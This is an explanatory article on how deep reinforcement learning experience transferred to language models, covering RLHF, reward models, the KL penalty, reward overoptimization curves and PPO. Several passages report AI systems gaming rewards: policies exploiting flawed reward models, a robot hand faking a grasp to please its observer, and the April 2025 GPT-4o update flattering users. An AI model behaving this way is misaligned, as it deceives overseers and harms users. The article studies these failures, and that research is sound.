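# How deep reinforcement learning experience transferred to language models

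## Deep reinforcement learning before language models, and what its practitioners believed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more of a numerical reward. Deep reinforcement learning, or deep RL, uses a neural network to choose the actions. Its modern period began in 2013, when the London laboratory DeepMind trained a network to play Atari video games from the screen image. Over the next six years, deep RL produced some of the best-known results in artificial intelligence, including programs that beat champions at Go and the computer game Dota 2, simulated bodies that learned to run, and a robot hand that could turn a Rubik's cube.

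Language models, which are networks trained to predict text, then became the focus of much of the field. Many of the people who built and studied them had spent years on Atari, Go and simulated robots. That work had given them expectations about how hard it is to write down a reward, how an agent first finds good behaviour, and whether training on reward produces something that pursues goals. Work on language models tested those expectations, and the results are evidence about whether hands-on experience with one kind of AI system gives people good judgment about the next.

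### The basic loop, on one Atari game

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen and bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. At each step, a deep RL agent receives an observation, here the last few frames of the screen, and picks an action: left, right, launch the ball, or nothing. The game moves on by a few frames and returns a new observation and a reward equal to the points just scored. This repeats until the player has lost every ball, which ends the episode, and then a new episode begins.

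The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep RL it is usually a network that outputs a probability for each action. Its weights start random, so at first the paddle jitters. Occasionally the paddle happens to be under the ball, a brick breaks, and the agent receives a reward. The training algorithm then has to determine which of the preceding actions helped produce that reward.

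It does this by adding up the rewards that followed each action, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ is a discount factor, often 0.99. At that value, a brick broken a hundred steps later counts for a little over a third of its points. Many agents also have a value function, or critic, which is a second network that predicts G from the current screen. If the critic predicts 5 and G turns out to be 8, the action did better than expected by 3, and the update raises its probability in proportion to that difference. If G turns out to be 2, the update lowers the probability. DeepMind's Atari program, the deep Q-network (DQN), used the same loop but had no separate policy. One network estimated the value of each action, and the program mostly took the action with the highest estimate.

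Most of the trouble that practitioners remember arose because the agent learns only from situations that its own behaviour brings about. A policy that never gets the ball behind the wall of bricks cannot learn how many points it could score there. Exploration means trying actions that the policy does not yet favour in order to find better ones, but too much of it produces junk data.

### How a language model comes to meet a reward

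Pretraining a language model involves no reward. Engineers feed the network a huge number of documents, and at every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so the penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) describes this as a form of imitation learning, since the model learns to copy human authors. The model gets some correction from every token, whereas a program learning Go gets one result at the end of each game.

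Developers then usually fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good answers, with the same kind of penalty. After that, they train it with rewards in one of two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to raise the reward model's score. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train its R1 model, released in January 2025, on mathematics and programming problems. According to Understanding AI, the model's responses kept getting longer during training.

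The reinforcement learning terms used for Breakout also apply to language models, though they refer to very different things. The observation is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the episode is one answer.

| | Atari agent | Language model, single answers | Language model using tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | Pretrained on text | Pretrained, usually also tuned to follow instructions |
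| Actions | Up to 18 combinations of joystick and button | One token out of tens of thousands or more | Tokens, some of which form commands to other programs |
| Randomness in the environment | Little, unless researchers add it | None after the prompt: the chosen token joins the text | Some: websites, programs and users respond unpredictably |
| When reward arrives | At each change in the score | Usually once, at the end | Usually at the end, for instance when tests pass |
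| Length of an episode | Minutes of play, often thousands of decisions | From a few tokens to tens of thousands | Many rounds of command and response |

The starting point probably matters most. Deep RL works for language, despite the huge number of possible actions, because pretraining has already ruled out nearly all of the bad ones. A network with random weights would have about a one in 10⁴⁷ chance of producing a particular ten-token sentence from a vocabulary of 50,000, so in practice it would never see a reward or learn anything. A pretrained model may already solve one problem in a hundred, in which case sixty-four attempts give it a roughly even chance of at least one success to learn from.

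### The people who changed fields

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had developed training algorithms for simulated robots, including PPO, which OpenAI later used for its chatbots. Paul Christiano at OpenAI and Jan Leike at DeepMind had worked together on learning a reward from human comparisons, first for Atari games and simulated bodies. Dario Amodei, who had come to reinforcement learning from speech recognition at Baidu, co-authored that work and had written about agents that exploit badly chosen rewards. He later led OpenAI's work on large language models and then co-founded Anthropic.

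Andrej Karpathy came from computer vision and, while at OpenAI, wrote a widely read tutorial on training a network to play Pong. Alex Irpan worked on robot learning at Google Brain. David Silver led AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Noam Brown had built expert-level programs for poker and the board game Diplomacy before he joined OpenAI, though his poker program Libratus used counterfactual regret minimization rather than deep RL. That method improves a strategy by tracking how much better each alternative would have done. Others came from OpenAI's game and robot teams. Jakub Pachocki, who led research on the Dota bot, became the company's chief scientist in 2024. Bob McGrew and Jerry Tworek both worked on the robot hand before taking leading roles in the company's work on language models.

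Richard Sutton is co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning and a central figure in its theory. He did not move to language models, and he remained a critic of them as a route to intelligence. He has as much experience of reinforcement learning as anyone, but drew a different conclusion from it than the researchers who did move. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* introduces him as co-founder, with his former student Khurram Javed, of a new venture called Oak Lab.

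### What experience had taught by 2018

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes three assumptions that researchers in the field shared but seldom examined. They concentrated on modelling environments and had no agreed model of an agent. They thought of learning as a search for a solution, after which learning could stop. They also accepted the reward hypothesis, that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. The paper cites later mathematical work showing that this hypothesis holds only if preferences obey five axioms. One axiom requires that any two outcomes be comparable, so the hypothesis fails for a person who sees no common measure for happiness and justice.

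The rest of what practitioners believed came from watching training runs fail. The best record of those failures is Irpan's (2018) essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, which collects examples from published papers, colleagues and his own work.

His first complaint was how much practice deep reinforcement learning required. Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, needed about 18 million frames to reach human level by the median score over 57 Atari games. That is 83 hours of play at 60 frames a second, for games that most people pick up in minutes. The DQN of 2015 had not reached that level after 200 million frames. Simulated robots with a handful of joints needed between 100,000 and 10 million steps to learn, even though they were given the exact position of every joint. Other methods often did better, too. For example, an ordinary search algorithm with access to the Atari emulator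 easily outscored DQN.

Rewards were also hard to design. In one project, a robot arm had to stack a red block on a blue one, and for the lifting stage the designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The policy learned to tip the block over, which raises that face without lifting the block. Rewarding only a finished stack would have prevented this, but such a sparse reward often leaves an untrained agent with nothing to learn from. Irpan also gave an example from text, in which researchers at Salesforce trained a summarizer to maximize ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with reference summaries. The score rose but the output degenerated into sentence fragments, and the researchers chose a different model.

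Irpan thought that such cases got too much attention, and that agents more commonly failed in a duller way, by settling on a mediocre behaviour and never improving on it. His favourite example was a simulated two-legged runner, rewarded for forward speed, that learned to shuffle along on its back. He guessed that falling forward had earned more reward than standing still in the early random trials, that a stronger push had then produced a flip, and that from there it was easier to learn to wriggle than to get up. A better reward would not obviously have helped, since the existing one already matched what the designer wanted.

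Irpan was most annoyed that nobody could rely on getting the same result twice. He trained ten agents on the small problem of balancing a pendulum, using identical settings but different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run). Seven learned and three did not, which counted as success by the field's standards. He had allowed two or three weeks to reproduce one published algorithm but needed six, largely because a failed run looks the same whether the cause is a bug or bad luck. He quotes a comment by Karpathy that supervised learning "wants to work", while RL "must be forced to work".

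An agent that played one Atari game well also wouldn't necessarily play another well. OpenAI tried to overcome this with Universe, a large collection of games and web tasks, but Irpan had heard that it proved too difficult. He found that some conditions recurred in deep RL's successes: nearly unlimited experience that was easy to generate, a simplified version of the problem, a reward that was hard to game or at least came often, and, in competitive games, an opponent that improved at the same pace.

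Irpan's essay is openly one-sided as evidence. He says he usually cites papers for their negative examples, and several of his best stories about rewards are second-hand. But the measurements come from published papers or his own runs, and they fit what Karpathy reported from another laboratory.

Irpan (2018) closed by listing nine ways in which deep RL might come to work. One was to use it only as a fine-tuning step after supervised learning, as the first AlphaGo had done. He also suggested learning the reward from human ratings, and giving the agent a good prior so that it would not have to start from nothing. Together, these three ideas come close to describing RLHF four years before ChatGPT, though he listed them separately, among six others. For the prior he looked to metalearning, in which a system practises on many tasks to learn new ones faster, and he did not list text prediction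 on a huge scale. He also doubted that more hardware would fix everything.

### How Irpan marked his own forecasts

In August 2020 Irpan estimated a 10% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2070. He defined it as a system that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work. In January 2024, Irpan (2024) moved the 10% date from 2035 to 2028, raised the chance by 2035 to 25% and kept the other two estimates. His estimate of how much progress comes from computing power rather than ideas rose from 50% in 2015 to 65% in 2020 and 80% in 2024.

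Irpan gave himself credit for having taken scale seriously, but he had underestimated next-token prediction. In 2020 he had written that GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, had no notion of intent, and that building intent into its training would be far harder than it sounded. Fine-tuning on examples of instructions and responses turned out to be enough to make a model act as if it followed intent, and Irpan now thought that was close enough to actually following it. This looks like an error that experience in deep RL would encourage, because purposeful behaviour in that field came only from reward, so a model trained without reward seemed to lack the essential part.

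His record on reinforcement learning itself is better. When people complained that deep RL was inefficient, he used to reply that training from scratch was a way to benchmark methods, and that people would eventually apply RL to models trained by other means. That happened, and he was "not happy about it". People who worked on RLHF told him that almost any RL algorithm gave acceptable results if the preference data were good, so the algorithms his field had spent years refining made little difference.

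By the end of that year Irpan had moved to an AI safety team, and OpenAI had released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. The release of o1 worried him somewhat (Irpan, 2024). He thought RLHF had behaved well largely because a penalty kept the policy close to the model it started from, which made it barely reinforcement learning. He guessed, without giving a derivation, that a system trained mainly by imitation, with a little RL at the end, was 5 to 50 times more likely to be aligned with human intentions than an equally capable one trained mainly by RL. He now thought the old lessons about rewards, which had seemed not to matter much for chatbots, were important again.

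### Two changes of mood

In 2016 many people believed deep RL would lead to general intelligence, and one of Silver's slides at a machine learning conference that year read "DL + RL = AGI", where DL stands for deep learning. *Three seasons of RL*, a 2023 retrospective by Gilbert and RLHF researcher Nathan Lambert, argues that RL had served as a metaphor for general intelligence in that period, and that the success of language models had turned it into a tool, one step in making something else. The third season treats RL as a framework for understanding any system that shapes the behaviour it later learns from, such as TikTok's recommendations. A chronology by Lambert and Finbarr Timbers for Interconnects includes an era of slowdown, when DeepMind and OpenAI no longer had major RL projects, and later, under 2023, "doubt of RL". By 2022 people were quoting an old image of Yann LeCun's, in which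 self-supervised learning is the cake, supervised learning the icing and RL the cherry. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* maps these three layers onto pretraining, instruction tuning and reward training.

Reinforcement learning (RL) returned quickly. In August 2024 Karpathy wrote, in a passage reproduced by Simon Willison, that nobody had convincingly shown production-grade "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain, because open-ended tasks have no equivalent of winning the game. OpenAI announced o1 the following month, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. According to Understanding AI, companies had already begun to move a growing share of their training budgets from pretraining to later stages. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy called RL with verifiable rewards the new major stage of training. However, The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy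 says he's bearish on reinforcement learning* reports that he doubted the method itself, though he saw promise in large and varied sets of training environments.

### Four possible verdicts

Deep RL practitioners held several expectations that are specific enough to test against language models. They expected that people could teach a reward by comparing behaviours, and that algorithms tuned on simulated robots would carry over, including the value function. They thought that exploration would be the bottleneck, that imitation would break down as small errors compounded, and that varied training environments would help. They expected search and self-play to take a system beyond its teachers. They also expected that agents would exploit any flaws in their reward, that training on reward would produce agents with goals, and that human data would eventually become unnecessary.

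An expectation has held if experiments on language models confirm it roughly as practitioners stated it. It has held after a change if it is true only under a condition they left out, such as starting from a pretrained model. It has failed if the systems that should have confirmed it behaved differently. It is undecided if the evidence conflicts or if nobody has built the system that would settle it. These verdicts can change over time. The belief that "reinforcement learning will be important", for example, looked right in 2016, wrong in 2022 and right again in 2025.

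Most accounts of who expected what are retrospective and deserve some suspicion, because interviewers seek out the people whose bets paid off, and those people remember their reasons as clearer than they were. In a May 2024 talk on planning and search, which Irpan quotes, Brown said that "everything's obvious in retrospect", but that it had not been obvious at the time that such methods would work so well. Irpan writes that years before o1 he read and liked a paper on board games that measured how far extra computation during play can replace extra training. He did not follow the thought through, and he supposes this is part of the reason he was writing about o1 instead of building it. Dated statements, such as Irpan's 2018 essay or the odds he gave in 2020, are therefore stronger evidence than recollections. A bet is also stronger evidence of what someone expected than one item on a list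 of nine possibilities.

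## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Designers of deep RL systems often knew what behavior they wanted but could not write it as a formula, as with the robot arm that tipped a block over instead of lifting it. Irpan suggested in 2018 that human ratings might supply the reward, and a team from OpenAI and DeepMind had already tried something similar. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people pick the better of two short clips of an agent, over many pairs, and trained a reward model on their choices. Five years later, OpenAI used much the same procedure to make GPT-3 follow instructions.

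### Teaching a backflip

Three processes ran at the same time. In the first, the agent acted in its environment, and a standard RL algorithm adjusted the policy to earn more of the reward predicted by the reward model. In the second, software cut pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, from the agent's recent behaviour and showed them to a person, who chose one, called them equal or declined to compare them. In the third, the reward model trained on all the judgments so far. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

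The reward model gives a number to every moment of a clip, and the sum is the clip's score, s. The scores translate into a predicted choice:

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

This way of turning scores into a probability is called the Bradley–Terry model, and chess ratings work in a similar way. If the first clip scores 2 and the second scores 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is 73%. The loss is −log of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Here it is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, and training changes the scores to reduce the total loss. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to all of them would not change the predictions, and the researchers rescaled the rewards to an average of zero. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people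 make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

The researchers asked people for comparisons instead of scores because the comparisons were more consistent. On eight simulated-robot tasks, an agent trained with 700 human comparisons performed almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The researchers then tried behaviours for which nobody had a reward formula. A one-legged simulated robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

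The results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 3,300 artificial comparisons, which a program derived from the real score, the agent matched or came close to ordinary RL on Pong and BeamRider. In Breakout it improved but never matched ordinary RL, and with 5,500 human comparisons the Q\*bert agent failed to beat the first level. In the racing game Enduro, human comparisons worked better than a standard RL algorithm using the game's own score. Random driving rarely overtakes another car, so the score gives little feedback early on, but people also gave credit for getting closer to one. Each human-feedback result came from a single run, which is weak evidence given how much runs varied at the time.

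One failure in these experiments later mattered a great deal for language models. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model was trained only on early, clumsy play. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, and the rallies repeated the same pattern indefinitely. The reward model had learned part of the game, but that part was a poor guide in the situations the policy later reached. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

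### What had to be added for text

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model. They trained it to continue passages from novels in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize articles and Reddit posts. For each prompt, people chose the best of four outputs, which made better use of the time they spent reading the prompt.

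Both networks began as copies of the pretrained model, whereas the Atari agents had learned from scratch. The reward model could learn from relatively few comparisons because it needed only a new final layer that outputs a number, and the rest of the network could already process language. People preferred the continuations of a model trained with 5,000 comparisons to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. Four times as many comparisons brought no clear improvement.

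A pretrained start also gives training something to destroy. An Atari policy with random weights loses nothing by changing completely, whereas a language model that chases a reward for cheerfulness can forget how to write. When Ziegler and colleagues let it do so, the output degenerated into strings like "easily easily easily!". They prevented this by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

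Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) and ρ(y|x) are the probabilities of the answer under the current policy and the starting model. Suppose the policy has become 100 times as likely as the starting model to write a certain summary. The logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so with β at 0.1, the value used for news articles, the penalty is 0.46. Ziegler and colleagues had scaled the scores to have a standard deviation of 1 across the starting model's answers, so this penalty is nearly half a standard deviation. The logarithm of the probability ratio, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model, so the term is called the KL penalty.

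The idea for the penalty came from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it in 2017 to fine-tune sequence-generating networks, including one for music with rewards based on music theory, and in 2019 for dialogue. With the penalty, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) exp(r/β), so it reweights what the starting model would have written. The reweighting can still be drastic. At β = 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies an answer's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

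An accident showed that the penalty can keep text fluent even when the reward is wrong. While reorganizing their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training pushed the policy toward the worst-rated text while keeping it close to natural language. The researchers had instructed labellers to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the run had finished. In this case the penalty made the outcome worse, since gibberish would have been harmless.

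### From copied sentences to InstructGPT

The summaries exposed a different weakness, which was that the policy learned what the labellers rewarded and this was not what the researchers wanted. After 60,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, which Ziegler and colleagues found worrying. The model was mostly copying. It lifted whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, although it had learned to skip greetings and other preamble. Labellers liked the first three sentences of the source even better than the model's summaries. Copied sentences are usually accurate, the instructions did not forbid copying, and some labellers seem to have checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. When choosing the best of four outputs, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but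 with the labellers only about 40% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

The team also had trouble applying the lesson from Pong, which was to keep collecting feedback during training. Continuous feedback seemed to help with summaries, where labellers preferred the resulting model about two-thirds of the time, but it made no difference to style. It also made the software fragile, and bad labellers had often done damage before anyone noticed them. The researchers recommended working in batches: collecting comparisons, training the reward model, training the policy, then repeating.

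In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) followed that advice and put much more effort into training labellers, answering their questions in a chat room and monitoring their judgments. Labellers came to agree with researchers on the better of two summaries 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. They collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on this feedback, beat the human-written summaries in 61% of comparisons, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate those summaries.

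Length accounts for part of the gain, since the trained models wrote longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. The reward model was biased toward longer summaries, however. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

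Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from one task to the varied prompts OpenAI's customers submitted. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used PPO to train the fine-tuned GPT-3 against that reward model, on 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels.

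At the full size of 175 billion parameters, people preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should draw only on the supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Some scores on standard language tests dropped, but the team recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the reward training. Contractors who had produced no training data liked the model about as much as those who had, so it had not merely learned the particular tastes of the contractors who trained it. Ouyang and colleagues still describe the target as the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than human values in general.

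The expectation that people could teach a reward by comparing behaviours therefore held for language models, with some changes to the method. The loss function stayed almost the same from robots to chat assistants. The pretrained starting point and the penalty were new, and managing labellers became a much larger part of the work than it had been when teaching a robot to backflip.

### What happens when a policy pushes too hard

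Stiennon and colleagues also tested how long the reward model stayed useful. They trained a series of policies against an early version of it, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked people to judge the results. As the penalty weakened, quality rose and then fell, while the reward model's predictions stayed high. With the weakest penalties, its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences, the same kind of failure as in Pong.

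Mapping the effect in detail would have taken a huge number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on them, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimized policies against the proxies. They could then read off the true reward at every stage. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that reinforcement learning followed this curve:

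true reward = d (α − β log d)

The constant α determines the size of the early gains, and β determines how quickly they turn into losses. (This β is unrelated to the β in the penalty.) In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model lowered β and left α nearly unchanged. In an example with values made up for easy arithmetic, α is 1 for both models, and β is 0.5 for the small reward model and 0.4 for the larger one.

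| KL divergence | d | True reward, smaller reward model (β = 0.5) | True reward, larger reward model (β = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.98 | 1.78 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 0.00 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 10 | −1.51 | 0.79 |

With the smaller reward model, the best point to stop training is at a divergence of about 7.4. By 55 the policy is no better than before training, and after that it is worse. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so it doesn't show this decline.

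Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, without any training. With this method, the true reward follows d(α − βd). They chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000, which is stronger support than a good fit to data they had already seen.

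The team also found that the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't raise the true reward at a given distance, though they warned that this could depend on their settings. By their formula, collecting new comparisons during training should help a great deal. If training against the smaller reward model to d = 5 were split into four stages of equal distance, with a new reward model for each, the true reward would be 4.4 instead of 0.98. This calculation assumes that the distances add up and that each new model is as good as the first, so the size of the gain is hard to believe, but an improvement would be consistent with what happened in Pong.

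Some developers later dropped the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a loss that trains the language model on the comparisons directly, without sampling new answers during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods still overoptimize, and that Gao and colleagues' curve also fits them when GPT-4's verdicts are used in place of the true reward. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

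Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of human data changes the picture. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their idealized model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL divergence of at most K, informed by M comparisons, can then gain no more than

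σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of many draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by an amount that grows very slowly with their number. With p = 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow 5.4. The formula also suggests how far to let a policy drift, namely by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

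To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest true reward they could reach grew as predicted, with an R² of 0.99 for the smallest proxy, while growth in proportion to M fitted badly, with an R² of 0.57. For that proxy, a logarithm fitted as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the evidence for strongly diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. They selected and reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model in place of people, so the evidence that human approval follows such a curve still comes largely from Stiennon and colleagues' experiment with summaries.

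### Karpathy's objection

Karpathy's August 2024 post about "actual RL" was mainly an attack on RLHF, which he called "just barely RL". He asked readers to imagine AlphaGo trained this way. People would compare pairs of Go positions and say which they liked better, a network would be trained to predict their preferences, and the program would be trained to get high scores from the network. Karpathy thought this would fail because liking a position is a poor substitute for winning the game, and because the program would soon reach odd positions that the network rated highly by mistake. He thought that reward models for chat assistants had both defects. They score what raters would probably like rather than whether a response solves the user's problem, and developers have to stop training early, before the policy learns to produce nonsense that scores well.

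Gao and colleagues' curves support the second point. Two of the three researchers, Schulman and Hilton, had also worked on InstructGPT and had come to a similar practical conclusion before he wrote. The first point is harder to judge because it depends on the alternative. For summaries, the realistic alternative to a learned reward was an automatic measure such as ROUGE, and when Stiennon and colleagues optimized for ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with a learned reward.

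One reason RLHF still helps, according to Karpathy, is that people can judge work they could not easily produce. For example, most labellers can choose the best of several poems, though few can write a good one on demand. Christiano and colleagues started from the same idea in 2017, aiming at tasks where people can recognize good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it. The model-written summaries that people preferred to human-written ones are evidence that people can judge better work than they produce.

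Irpan made the same point about RLHF but saw it as an advantage. The two views are compatible, since a method that cannot push far beyond human judgment disappoints people who want another AlphaGo but reassures those who worry about what a stronger optimizer would find.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users quickly noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI later said the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on April 28.

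*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published in May 2025, describes a training process that combines several reward signals with different weights. The update had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful by itself, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI published no experiment that isolated the new signal, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

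This failure differs from the one that Gao and colleagues measured, in which the policy exploited errors in the proxy reward and an independent score revealed it. Here the users' approval was real, so more thumbs-up data would have made the reward model better at predicting approval, which was the wrong target. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery in its release process and decided to release the model because of the good evaluation and trial results.

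People who worked on learned rewards had foreseen this. Christiano's team had trained a simulated robot hand that learned only to appear to grasp a ball, because that satisfied the person watching. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose judgments had trained it. Gao and colleagues listed the gap between what labellers choose and what they want as the main limitation of their study. These warnings had been in print for years, and OpenAI's own staff had written most of them, which suggests that foreseeing a problem does not by itself add a test for it to the release process.

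### Learned rewards since 2025

After o1 and R1, developers increasingly used programs to check mathematics and code, but they still used learned rewards for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, helpfulness and judgment about harmful requests. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues still described learning a proxy for user preferences, explicitly or implicitly, as a typical part of training after pretraining. The judgments now often come from models as well as people. For Kimi K2, released in July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had the model compare its own answers against written criteria, and used tasks with checkable results to keep its judgments accurate.

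According to its account of R1, DeepSeek used learned rewards cautiously. It avoided neural reward models for reasoning problems because it expected the policy to exploit them. It did use them for general helpfulness and harmlessness in a later training stage of 1,700 steps. It applied the rewards based on human preference only in the last 400 steps, because it had found that longer exposure led the model to game them.

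## The PPO algorithm and its parts

OpenAI trained InstructGPT against its reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman and colleagues tested on simulated robots and Atari games and published in 2017. Each part of PPO addresses a specific difficulty that had come up in such tasks. Researchers training a language model can remove the parts one at a time and see what gets worse, which makes PPO an unusually precise test of whether technical know-how transferred.

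### From a reward to an update

Suppose a policy writes the answer y to some prompt with probability π(y), and the answer earns a reward R(y). The average reward is a sum over every possible answer:

J = Σ π(y) R(y)

Training has to raise J, so it needs the gradient ∇J, which lists how much J would change with a small change in each of the network's weights. The reward for a given answer does not depend on the weights, so only the probabilities matter:

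∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y)

Nobody can add up this sum, because there are far too many possible answers. But by the rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y), so

∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y)

In this form the gradient is an average over answers the policy generates, so a few samples give an estimate of it. The training program samples an answer, obtains its reward, and changes the weights to make that answer more likely, in proportion to the reward. This estimate is the policy gradient, and the simplest algorithm that uses it is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the update raises or lowers the probability of every token in the answer.

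The estimate is right on average but can be very noisy. If one answer earns 101 and another earns 100, both samples push strongly upwards, and the small difference between them shows only after many samples. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. This leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero:

Σ π(y) b ∇log π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇1 = 0

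With the baseline b at 100.5, the better answer gets a push of +0.5 and the worse one gets −0.5. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and most disputes about PPO on language models are about how to estimate it.

In games such as Breakout, the program can also reduce variance by crediting each action only with the rewards that came after it. *LLM RL variance* explains why this helps little with language models. The reward usually depends on the whole answer, such as whether it is helpful or passes its tests, so all of the reward comes after the last token and every token gets the same credit.

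### The trouble behind each part

In a game with thousands of decisions, the final score depends on luck and on everything else the agent did, so a single baseline for the whole game removes little of the noise. The critic's prediction gives each situation its own baseline, and the advantage is the actual result minus that baseline.

That figure still includes all the luck in the rest of the game. A less noisy estimate looks only one step ahead and then consults the critic again:

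δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here V(sₜ) is the critic's prediction in situation sₜ, rₜ is the reward for the step, and γ is the discount factor. If the critic predicted 5 before the move, the move broke a brick worth 1, and the critic now predicts 6, then δ is 2 when γ is 1. Little luck enters into one step, but any error in the critic's predictions goes straight into the update. Statisticians call the first defect variance and the second bias. Generalized advantage estimation, another method from Schulman and colleagues, lets the user choose a mixture:

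Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

When λ is 0, only the one-step estimate remains. The intermediate predictions cancel out if λ and γ are both 1, leaving the actual total reward minus V(sₜ), which is noisy but unbiased. A common setting for λ was 0.95.

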